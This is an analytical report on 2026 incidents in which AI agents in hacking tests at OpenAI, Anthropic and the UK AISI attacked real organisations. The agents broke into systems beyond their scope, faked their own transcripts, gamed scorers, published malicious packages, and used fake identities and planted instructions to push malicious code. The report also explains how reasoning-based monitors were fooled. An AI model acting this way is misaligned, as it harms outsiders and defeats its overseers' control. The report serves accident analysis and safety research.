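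OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. The combination may have been unexpected, but the individual factors were not especially rare. OpenAI had deliberately made the model persistent, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. The company also acknowledges that it is difficult to make every problem solvable in the intended way when training at such a large scale.

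### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, study the incident at its offices for six days. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents wrote and did. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. More than 90% of the agents already active on the board when the attack began took part.

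OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If there were 20,000, about 3.5% attacked Hugging Face. The runs were not independent, so that percentage should not be treated as a failure rate per run. One agent posted the stolen credentials, another worked out how to run code on Hugging Face's machines, and hundreds of others built on what they had found. The attack is better counted as one incident in one large experiment, which is little evidence of how often similar experiments would go wrong.

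In July, OpenAI said that the models had been looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues reached a somewhat different conclusion after having an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. For about 60% of them, the main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and for roughly 30% it was to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to work out the secret strings without breaking into their targets. The agents had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they got each string, and they hoped to find something at Hugging Face that would help them fool it.

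OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so an agent could have submitted its string and passed. The attack was therefore mostly an attempt to defeat a safeguard that was not in place. If the agents had not believed in it, many might have cheated without attacking anything. ISO/IEC warns that a measure against one risk can create another, and this seems to apply here even though the agents only imagined the measure.

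The agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task. One noted that attacking outside infrastructure was out of scope but continued, reasoning that the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Ethical reservations occasionally made a difference, as when one agent refused to take part and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But a search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so.

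At least 20% of the agents showed an interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% succeeded in faking the record of some commands. The fakes investigators found were small experiments aimed at fooling the scorer, and they saw little sign of attempts to deceive people. Still, the same technique could weaken any monitor that relies on an agent's recorded actions.

The investigation had significant limits. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how well the safeguards had worked or what repairs OpenAI planned. OpenAI chose the period they examined, which ended before the July 19 attack on its own systems. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the published report. The investigators say this removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the cases they note. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing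 credits. They also acknowledge that, in making judgment calls while drafting the report, they took into account the risk that companies would stop inviting outsiders to investigate.

The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents had been deceptive. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable. The investigators traced a random sample of messages back to their authors and concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although the transcripts had gaps and recorded only a little over 90% of it. The figures on motive are much less reliable because nobody had time to check the classifications in detail. The investigation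 did not cover the safeguards, so the evidence on what they could have done comes only from OpenAI.

### Testing the missing safeguards

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the system prompt and surrounding software used in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could reduce this behaviour to less than 1% of its baseline rate. OpenAI also applied auto-review to records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

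A hundredfold reduction is impressive, especially since part of it presumably comes from written instructions, which are close to the bottom of ISO/IEC's ranking. But OpenAI does not give the baseline rate, so we cannot tell from the reduction how much risk remains. If agents compromised outside infrastructure in 40% of runs without the safeguards, reducing that rate to just under 1% of its original level would still leave almost 80 compromises in 20,000 runs. If the baseline was 1 in 1,000, the same reduction would leave fewer than one on average in the same number of runs.

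The number of trials matters too. By the rule of three, showing that a rate is below 0.4% takes about 750 runs without an incident, while showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000. OpenAI says the rate "can drop" to its reported figure, which could mean that the figure is typical or that it is the best of several results. The figure also may not apply to the research model that led the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated and locked away by late July.

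Harm may not fall in proportion to the number of agents that misbehave. A hundredfold reduction would have left about seven attackers instead of 700. A few capable agents might still have been enough, because so much depended on individual discoveries, but seven agents might never have found each other or had time to try so many approaches. The safeguards could therefore have reduced the harm by much more or much less than a hundredfold.

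The auto-review result is encouraging because a reviewer does not need to catch every dangerous action if the first flag ends the run. But it must catch one before the damage occurs, and the share of actions flagged does not show whether it would. OpenAI also does not report a false alarm rate, which matters because much of the permitted work in a hacking test looks dangerous. If 20,000 agents each took 1,000 actions and the reviewer wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless actions, staff would face about 20,000 false alarms.

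OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the system might do worse on an attack that looked different. An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and on June 27 staff received one and let the run continue.

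The results suggest that OpenAI removed more protection than its test required. A classifier that blocks hacking would have defeated the purpose of ExploitGym. An instruction to stay inside the test environment, or a reviewer that stops only actions directed outside it, would interfere much less. Either safeguard might lower a model's score somewhat by making it more cautious, but OpenAI could measure that effect by running a sample of tasks with and without the safeguard.

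### OpenAI's changes and California's suit

OpenAI removed the package server from its research environment and shut down the research model. It now requires high-risk agents to run in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network isolation, and bars them from reaching the internet, even indirectly through another service. It has also extended monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluations, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning event.

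The change most relevant to the June 27 decision is that OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under the old practice, a run could continue unless somebody decided to stop it. OpenAI is still building some of the new measures, including a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds. It has not published an estimate of the risk that will remain once all the measures are in place.

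On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI partly concedes the last point in its technical report, acknowledging that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

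The complaint and the technical report differ on how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to the technical report, OpenAI's own monitor raised an alert on July 19, and the company then contacted Hugging Face. The technical report's account may be no better for OpenAI's defence, because the report also shows that responders had found agents in control of the package server on July 5, before the attack began.

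The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents". According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27. The incidents may vary greatly in severity, and OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders cannot calculate a rate without the number of tests and a clear definition of lost control. The state accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide detailed information about the incidents.

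California is asking a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, return any money it obtained improperly and give up related profits. It also wants each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, to pay $2,500 for every proven violation of the competition law. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total just $400,000, though it could count them differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

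Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company also pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. These steps may count in its favour, but nearly all came after the attack. The comparison with other labs may not help OpenAI argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because it could have prepared for a problem known across the industry.

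## Anthropic's misconfigured tests, January to July 2026

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to check whether its own models had reached the internet during hacking tests. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, including the PyPI attack. In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, while assembling records for METR. In all four, a Claude model gained access to the systems of an organisation that was not part of the test.

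Irregular, a company that builds tests for AI developers, had supplied the environments. All four tests had the same open connection and false statement in the prompt as the PyPI test. Anthropic blames this error on a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts did not list which systems were in scope or limit where the agent could look for the secret string.

Because Anthropic had switched off its product safeguards, the models' safety training was the only thing protecting outsiders once the isolation failed.

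### What the agents did

The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because of another configuration error. It tried to give up seven more times. Between those attempts, it looked for other ways to finish, broke into a machine belonging to an unrelated party, changed the settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information.

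In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 struggled with its fictional target, found a real company with a nearly identical name online, and broke into that company instead. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, it also deleted a user's account. In July, Anthropic considered this the most serious harm it had found.

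An unreleased research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when that machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then scanned roughly 9,000 other systems and broke into one belonging to a company, where it downloaded files and left a script for controlling the system remotely. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.

In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to open an account on the registry. When it needed a phone number, it tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency to buy one. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed the finished package belonged to security firms.

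Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed the attacks while they were happening, and only the research model stopped on its own. The January run ended when the agent used up its budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied in detail ended after the company's server stopped responding, and Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out. Anthropic credits PyPI's automatic security systems with removing the package already online. In *Edition 14* of his newsletter, the journalist Hakan (2026) links to his own news story, whose headline credits a man from Vienna with stopping it. Both accounts could be true if someone's report set off the removal.

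In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office complained that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The office added that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January incident, which Anthropic disclosed later, strengthens this criticism because it went unnoticed for about seven months.

### The incident rate

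Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which it thought an agent could have reached the internet. Six led to attacks on real organisations, or about 4 per 100,000 (95% interval roughly 1.6 to 9.3). However, four of the six were runs of the same test against the same company, so they were hardly independent. Counting incidents instead of runs gives three in 141,006, or about 2 per 100,000 (interval 0.4 to 6.2).

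The review missed the January incident because the search that collected the records left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic has not published the size of that set, so the corrected rate is unknown. The seven runs would have to be divided by 141,006 plus the number of missing runs, which gives 4.6 per 100,000 if 10,000 runs were missing and 2.9 if 100,000 were.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no further incidents of similar severity. Seven affected runs in 481 million records is about 1.5 per 100 million, almost 3,000 times lower than the first rate. The rate fell only because the search covered more records. The wider search included training, many tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of "subagents", helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work. Most of these records may come from runs that had no open connection and no instruction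 to attack anything. Adding another 481 million records like them would halve the rate without making the tests safer.

An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Seven in 9.2 million, or about 1 in 1.3 million, isn't the right rate either, because a web address in a record does not prove that the agent could reach the site, and an agent with permission to browse may have had no reason to break into anything.

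The wider search is more useful as a check for missed incidents. It found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but a search that misses half of all incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. The result also depends on what counts as an incident. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes milder cases on real websites, including one type in which Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe and their impact minimal. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

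The most useful figure for someone planning a hacking test would be the chance that a stuck agent with an open internet connection attacks outsiders, but nobody can calculate it from the published numbers. Anthropic does not report how many times it ran the test in which Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. The rate for that test would be 40% if it ran ten times and 0.4% if it ran 1,000 times. The chance can be high in some conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) when the UK institute left the internet open on purpose. That rate is about 5,000 times the one from Anthropic's first review.

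### Replaying the attacks with warnings added

Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents to find out what might have stopped the agents. Researchers cut off the record of a run just before a harmful action, edited what the model had seen, and let the model continue. Repeating this many times with and without a written warning shows how often the model takes the action in each case, which directly tests such warnings as a safety measure.

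Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of replays with the record unchanged, and in 67% when researchers added a registration record showing that the company had existed for years. The rate fell to 23% when they instead added a notice from the company's system that access was not permitted, and to zero when the operator explicitly prohibited access.

When researchers paused the run and asked Opus 4.7 whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, but it also answered 75% of the time that it had authorisation. Its reasoning was that a company with the right name, reachable from the test network, must have agreed to take part. When asked who had granted permission, it acknowledged every time that it had none. Without prompting, it raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays.

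With the notice, more serious actions, such as altering data or trying to get around a login, also fell from about 21% of replays to 2%. When the model still went ahead, its actions were mostly limited to reading. The zero for the operator's instruction could still reflect a true rate of up to about 6%. All the published percentages fit 48 replays per version, and zero in 48 rules out only higher rates. That bound applies to one moment in one run, not to Opus 4.7 in general.

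Mythos 5 was much harder to stop. Researchers replayed the moment when it was about to commit to the PyPI attack and added technical signs that the internet was real. These signs raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. A single line stating that the machine was live on the public internet, and not a replica, stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. In 22% of those replays, it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package. That was reasonable, but a model that so often mistakes real systems for simulated ones might well have found another real system instead.

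The timing of reminders also mattered. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last text in its context, 55% of the time after one further turn of its own activity, and 40% after three turns. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents.

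This result is worrying for anyone who relies on instructions at the start of a run, because a run can continue long after them. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions in the PyPI incident. But the replays began when the agent was already heading towards an attack, so they did not test whether an early instruction would keep it from taking that path at all. It might, and Anthropic suggested in July that clear limits in the prompt would probably have kept the agents off the internet. The results are still a reason to repeat the limits throughout a long run, which takes little effort.

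The most effective change for the research model was telling it that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible, provided it gave a valid reason. When replayed from around the point where it discovered that its target was down, the model gave up within four turns every time. The January agent had tried to give up eight times. A working command for doing so would probably have prevented that attack, and adding one would have taken almost no effort.

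All of these results depend on simulation. When a replay ran for several turns, another Claude model made up the outside systems' responses, and AI graders classified most of the outcomes. The comparisons between versions are more reliable than the individual percentages because a grader's errors should affect each version roughly equally.

### From operational failure to misalignment

By September, Anthropic had dropped its July view that the incidents were mainly an operational failure and concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment. Anthropic calls one biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also regrets making strong claims in July about what Claude believed, based only on what Claude had written.

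The main evidence of bias comes from showing the models the same material out of context. Separate copies of Mythos 5 assessed each piece of output from the PyPI run on its own and judged 79% to be from real systems. During the run, the model's written reasoning clearly identified the evidence as real only 1% of the time. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31% while it was investigating whether its internet was real.

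Part of this gap may have an innocent explanation. The separate copies had to answer the question directly, while the agent in the PyPI run often ignored it. The copies also had not read Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access, which gave the original agent a reason to discount signs of a real network. But these differences do not fully explain the gap, because strong new evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote in the replays without changing what it did. The model also admitted possible harm 27% of the time when researchers described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise.

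Researchers also examined Mythos 5's internal activity. In 19% of the actions where the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated, they found a signal that it was representing those surroundings as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools used to interpret this activity can produce false explanations.

In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model had decided to stop, because it was the newest of the three models then under review. But in replays from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, which suggests the original decision was lucky. If each block of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending in a stop, the model would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic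 does not know which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

Anthropic could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause, but it found that it had removed a safety measure. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on tasks that reward a model for accepting that something is impossible. Weak evidence suggested that these tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. The released version had done slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now considers the choice a mistake. In a later experiment, it measured biased reasoning on a ten-point scale, where lower is better. A version trained on more tasks of this kind averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

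### Simulated repeats

Replays begin with another run's mistakes already in the record. To see how models behave from the start, Anthropic built new scenarios in which an AI auditor simulates the outside world. In one scenario, the agent gets a hacking exercise that it can solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted the runs in which the agent did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In another scenario, the agent gets an ordinary coding task that it cannot complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

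| Model | Runs with a severely harmful act | Runs with an attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 is clearly the worst in the hacking exercise. Anthropic also describes it as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Sonnet 4.6 tried more often by the company's own figures. The newer models try to leave their sandboxes much less often. In the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do much better than Mythos 5 but no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7, both of which attacked real organisations. A rate of about 30% in this exercise therefore gives little reassurance about how a model will behave in the real world.

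The percentages do not estimate how often such attacks would happen in practice, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic does not know how often agents in real use face an impossible task or unclear permission. Whenever an agent did something severely harmful, it had also written, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. Some of the simulated people may have revealed this, because an AI model wrote their messages. An agent that behaves badly only in simulations it correctly recognises would be harmless outside them, but Mythos 5 had mistaken the real internet for a simulation.

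Anthropic also built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, with easy technical steps so that the result would depend on a model's willingness rather than its skill. None of the eight models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating attacked in 38% of runs. This supports the theory that reward hacking in training contributed to OpenAI's incident. The eight models' results are less informative because there may have been too few runs to detect rare attacks. The margin of error on the 38%, roughly 26% to 52%, suggests about 50 runs. If the other models had as many runs each, their results rule out only attack rates above about 6%.

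A model can also look safe in one situation and not in another. Opus 5 declined to take the next harmful step every time Anthropic placed it at the key moment of the PyPI run, but it almost always took that step at the key moment of the research model's run. Mythos 5.1 was more consistent, declining in about 75% to 85% of replays at the key moments of all three runs. Each replay tested only a single turn, and an agent that runs for thousands of turns has many more chances to take a harmful step.

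### Which monitors would have caught the attacks

Anthropic tested several monitors on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifiers that block hacking in its products would have stopped all three incidents, but they would also have stopped the tests themselves, because they flagged the exercise's instructions within the first 7,000 tokens, before the agents had done anything wrong. In a hacking test, their false alarm rate would be close to 100%.

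The other two systems gave mixed results. Auto mode, a feature of the Claude Code programming tool, checks each action before it takes effect. Anthropic's offline monitor reads records after the event, so it can reveal an attack but not prevent one.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product classifiers | More than 40% of turns flagged | More than 40% of turns flagged | More than 40% of turns flagged |
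| Auto mode | 66% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Flagged, but probably only because the model described the harm |

Auto mode would probably have stopped Opus 4.7, which generally gave up its attack on the real company after being blocked. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different action and was blocked again. Auto mode let most of the research model's actions through, perhaps because they looked like part of an ordinary exercise, and Anthropic had told the monitor not to interfere with ordinary exercises.

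The offline monitor's failure on Mythos 5 is the most important of these results. The monitor reviewed the agent's reasoning along with its actions, and it treated the activity as permitted because the reasoning repeatedly described everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. This was another common-cause failure, because the same false conclusion caused both the model's own restraint and the monitor meant to back it up to fail.

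Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not solve the problem, because the offline monitor probably caught the research model only because that model wrote in its reasoning about the harm it had caused. Running one monitor with the reasoning and another without it would cover both cases but produce more false alarms. This may also matter for OpenAI, which now relies partly on monitoring its models' reasoning.

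Anthropic reports that a new real-time monitor reliably catches all these behaviours. But Anthropic built the monitor after the incidents, so success on three known examples is weak evidence that it would catch new ones. Anthropic does not report how often the monitor would interrupt a harmless test.

### Anthropic's changes and the outside review

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own tests, while it added other layers. It also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI was the only leading laboratory to have done so before.

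If an agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, the new real-time monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now agree to a set of rules. By default, they should run hacking tests with no internet access and verify before every evaluation that there is none. They should first have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution. Every prompt should state what is in scope.

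Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if someone misconfigures the network and leaves it open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and an agent that discovers the error may doubt everything else it has read about the test. The Opus 4.7 replays support this change, since an explicit prohibition worked much better than evidence that the company was real.

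Checking the network would have prevented all four incidents, but checking that tasks have solutions might have helped less. The January agent disabled its own target during the run, and the research model's target shut down after 24 hours, so both tasks could have passed a check at the start. A reliable way for models to give up on a task would cover such cases, but Anthropic's published rules don't include one.

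While reviewing its own recent tests, Anthropic found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, but none led to a break-in elsewhere. These look like near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. A count of near misses would be better evidence of the remaining risk than a handful of serious incidents, but Anthropic has not published one. Without that count, outsiders would need a long record without incidents to tell whether the risk has fallen. If the old rate was 4.3 incidents per 100,000 runs, Anthropic would need about 70,000 comparable runs without an incident to show at 95% confidence that the rate has fallen. Even that might not be enough, because incidents tend to cluster in particular tests.

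In September, METR agreed to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. The agreement gave it access to records from outside the period of the attacks and to employees free to share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December. In October, it published a separate and much more limited assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review was based only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. Nearly everything known about why the models attacked, and what would have stopped them, therefore still comes from Anthropic.

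## The UK AI Security Institute's open-internet test, July 2026

AISI deliberately gave the agents in its test access to the internet. Between July 25 and July 28, 2026, some of them used it to act against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created several fake identities to argue for it.

The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must break into to find a protected piece of data. It tested seven models in 122 runs. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which it could do as a trusted tester.

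### Why the institute left the internet open

AISI gave the agents internet access to make the test realistic and to let them download tools. Containment carries its own risk, because a test without internet access might understate a model's abilities, and a developer who relied on the result might then release the model with too few safeguards.

The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models, and later conceded that it had not revisited this judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. The internet connection had stayed the same, but the agents had become much better at finding unintended routes. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, four days before AISI's agents began to misbehave, was also a public warning.

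The institute had also relied on alignment training to keep the agents within bounds. It did not tell them to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access) or to leave outsiders alone. The task listed forbidden targets, but no such list can name everyone on the internet. A list of permitted targets would have ruled out the maintainer without having to name them.

As a compromise, AISI could have let the agents fetch tools from approved sites while blocking everything else. It already used similar fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. This would have made the test less realistic, because a real attacker can register accounts and contact strangers. But contacting real strangers seems unnecessary if the aim was to see whether an agent could break into a simulated network.

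### How often the agents went out of bounds

The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
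| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

Mythos 5 looks clearly more prone to this behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two were equally prone, there would be a less than 2% chance that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for one or none of their ten affected runs. However, that calculation and the intervals in the table assume that the runs were independent, and they were not.

One agent left public messages on GitHub, the platform that hosts the targeted project, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. The security news site CyberScoop reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused another agent's GitHub tokens, a kind of login credential. GPT-5.6 Sol's only affected run therefore depended at least partly on an earlier agent's actions.

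This dependence makes the rates less certain. If the 122 runs carried only as much information as 40 independent ones, the overall interval would widen to roughly 3% to 21%. The dependence may also have raised the rate, because an agent that found working accounts had an easier route to misconduct than one starting from nothing. Resetting the test machines between runs would not have removed the dependence, since the messages were on a public website. The open connection let the agents store and share information, much as the package server did in OpenAI's test.

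In a number of runs, the agent misbehaved because a misconfigured prompt made the task appear impossible to solve without going out of bounds. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so correcting the prompts would not have prevented all of the misconduct.

### Three days to detect, one hour to stop

The misconduct began on July 25, and the institute's security team noticed it on the morning of July 28. The team running the test started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines.

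The one-hour response was good, and much faster than the five and a half hours OpenAI took to begin stopping its runs on July 19. But the alert came about 55 to 85 hours after the activity started, depending on when on July 25 it began. Halving that delay would have saved more than a day, compared with 30 minutes from halving the response time.

The alert was partly luck. An agent had used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions, and the institute's general security monitoring flagged the data leaving through it. If GitHub had not restricted the agent, the agent might have had no reason to use Tor, and its traffic might have looked like ordinary web use. Nobody had built a monitor for what the agents did to other people, and by the time of the alert, one agent had already submitted its malicious code and contacted strangers.

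### The maintainer's refusal

The attack on the software project was a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through code they already trust. Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers and submitted a pull request, a proposed change to the code, with something malicious hidden in it. It then used its fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the change, and planted instructions meant to trick other people's AI coding assistants. When someone challenged the pull request in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

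The maintainer refused to approve the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. Both acted sensibly without knowing they were part of a test, and AISI acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. If the maintainer had approved the code, no technical barrier on AISI's side would have stopped it.

One refusal is weak evidence of how reliable this protection is, because one success in one trial is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Even if maintainers caught 19 out of 20 such attempts, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of ten attempts got through. An agent can also make many attempts with little effort, while the maintainer has to check each one.

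The institute has found no evidence of resulting harm, though it says some actions had limited real-world effects. Anthropic describes the actions as having "impacted real people and organizations". The two accounts are compatible, because a maintainer who has to deal with a string of fake accounts suffers an unintended consequence even if the attack fails.

### What happened when the model knew its target was real

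During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", which suggested that it might have mistaken them for characters in the exercise. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 23, 2026) introduces a study of whether this mistake caused the attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with better information.

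A model can read only so much text at once, so an agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers produced such a summary of the history up to just before Mythos 5 submitted its code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and then added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. The model continued from there for up to 50 turns, while an AI simulator with no internet access made up the responses to its actions. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the maintainer.

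The clarifications changed the model's answers but did not lower its attack rate. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every replay. Ignorance of these facts therefore cannot fully explain the attacks, and an operator cannot rely on correcting a model's beliefs to change its behavior.

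An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays (12%, 95% interval about 4% to 30%). A prohibition was also more effective than evidence in Anthropic's replays of the Opus 4.7 incident. Operators normally state limits in their prompt, which a model might follow more reliably than its own summary, but the researchers did not test this. They counted preparation as continuing the attack, so the percentages do not measure how often the model would have done damage.

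The model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. The most common, which appeared in about 90% of answers, was that the project contained an instruction file for Claude, but many human programmers use Claude and keep such a file. Another was that the clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year.

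Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. They had no access to the training data, so this remains a hypothesis, though it is consistent with Anthropic's finding of biased reasoning in its own incidents.

Anthropic published a companion assessment on the same day. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that it called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". That is a stronger charge than confusion, and the replays lend it some support, since a merely confused agent should have changed course once it had the facts. The two assessments are not completely independent, because Anthropic, which built the model, and the Institute, which ran the test, shared transcripts and discussed their findings. METR also has access to the transcripts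 for a separate review.

### Newer models and the cost of simulation

The researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the incident was a one-off. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Simulated runs | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
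| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
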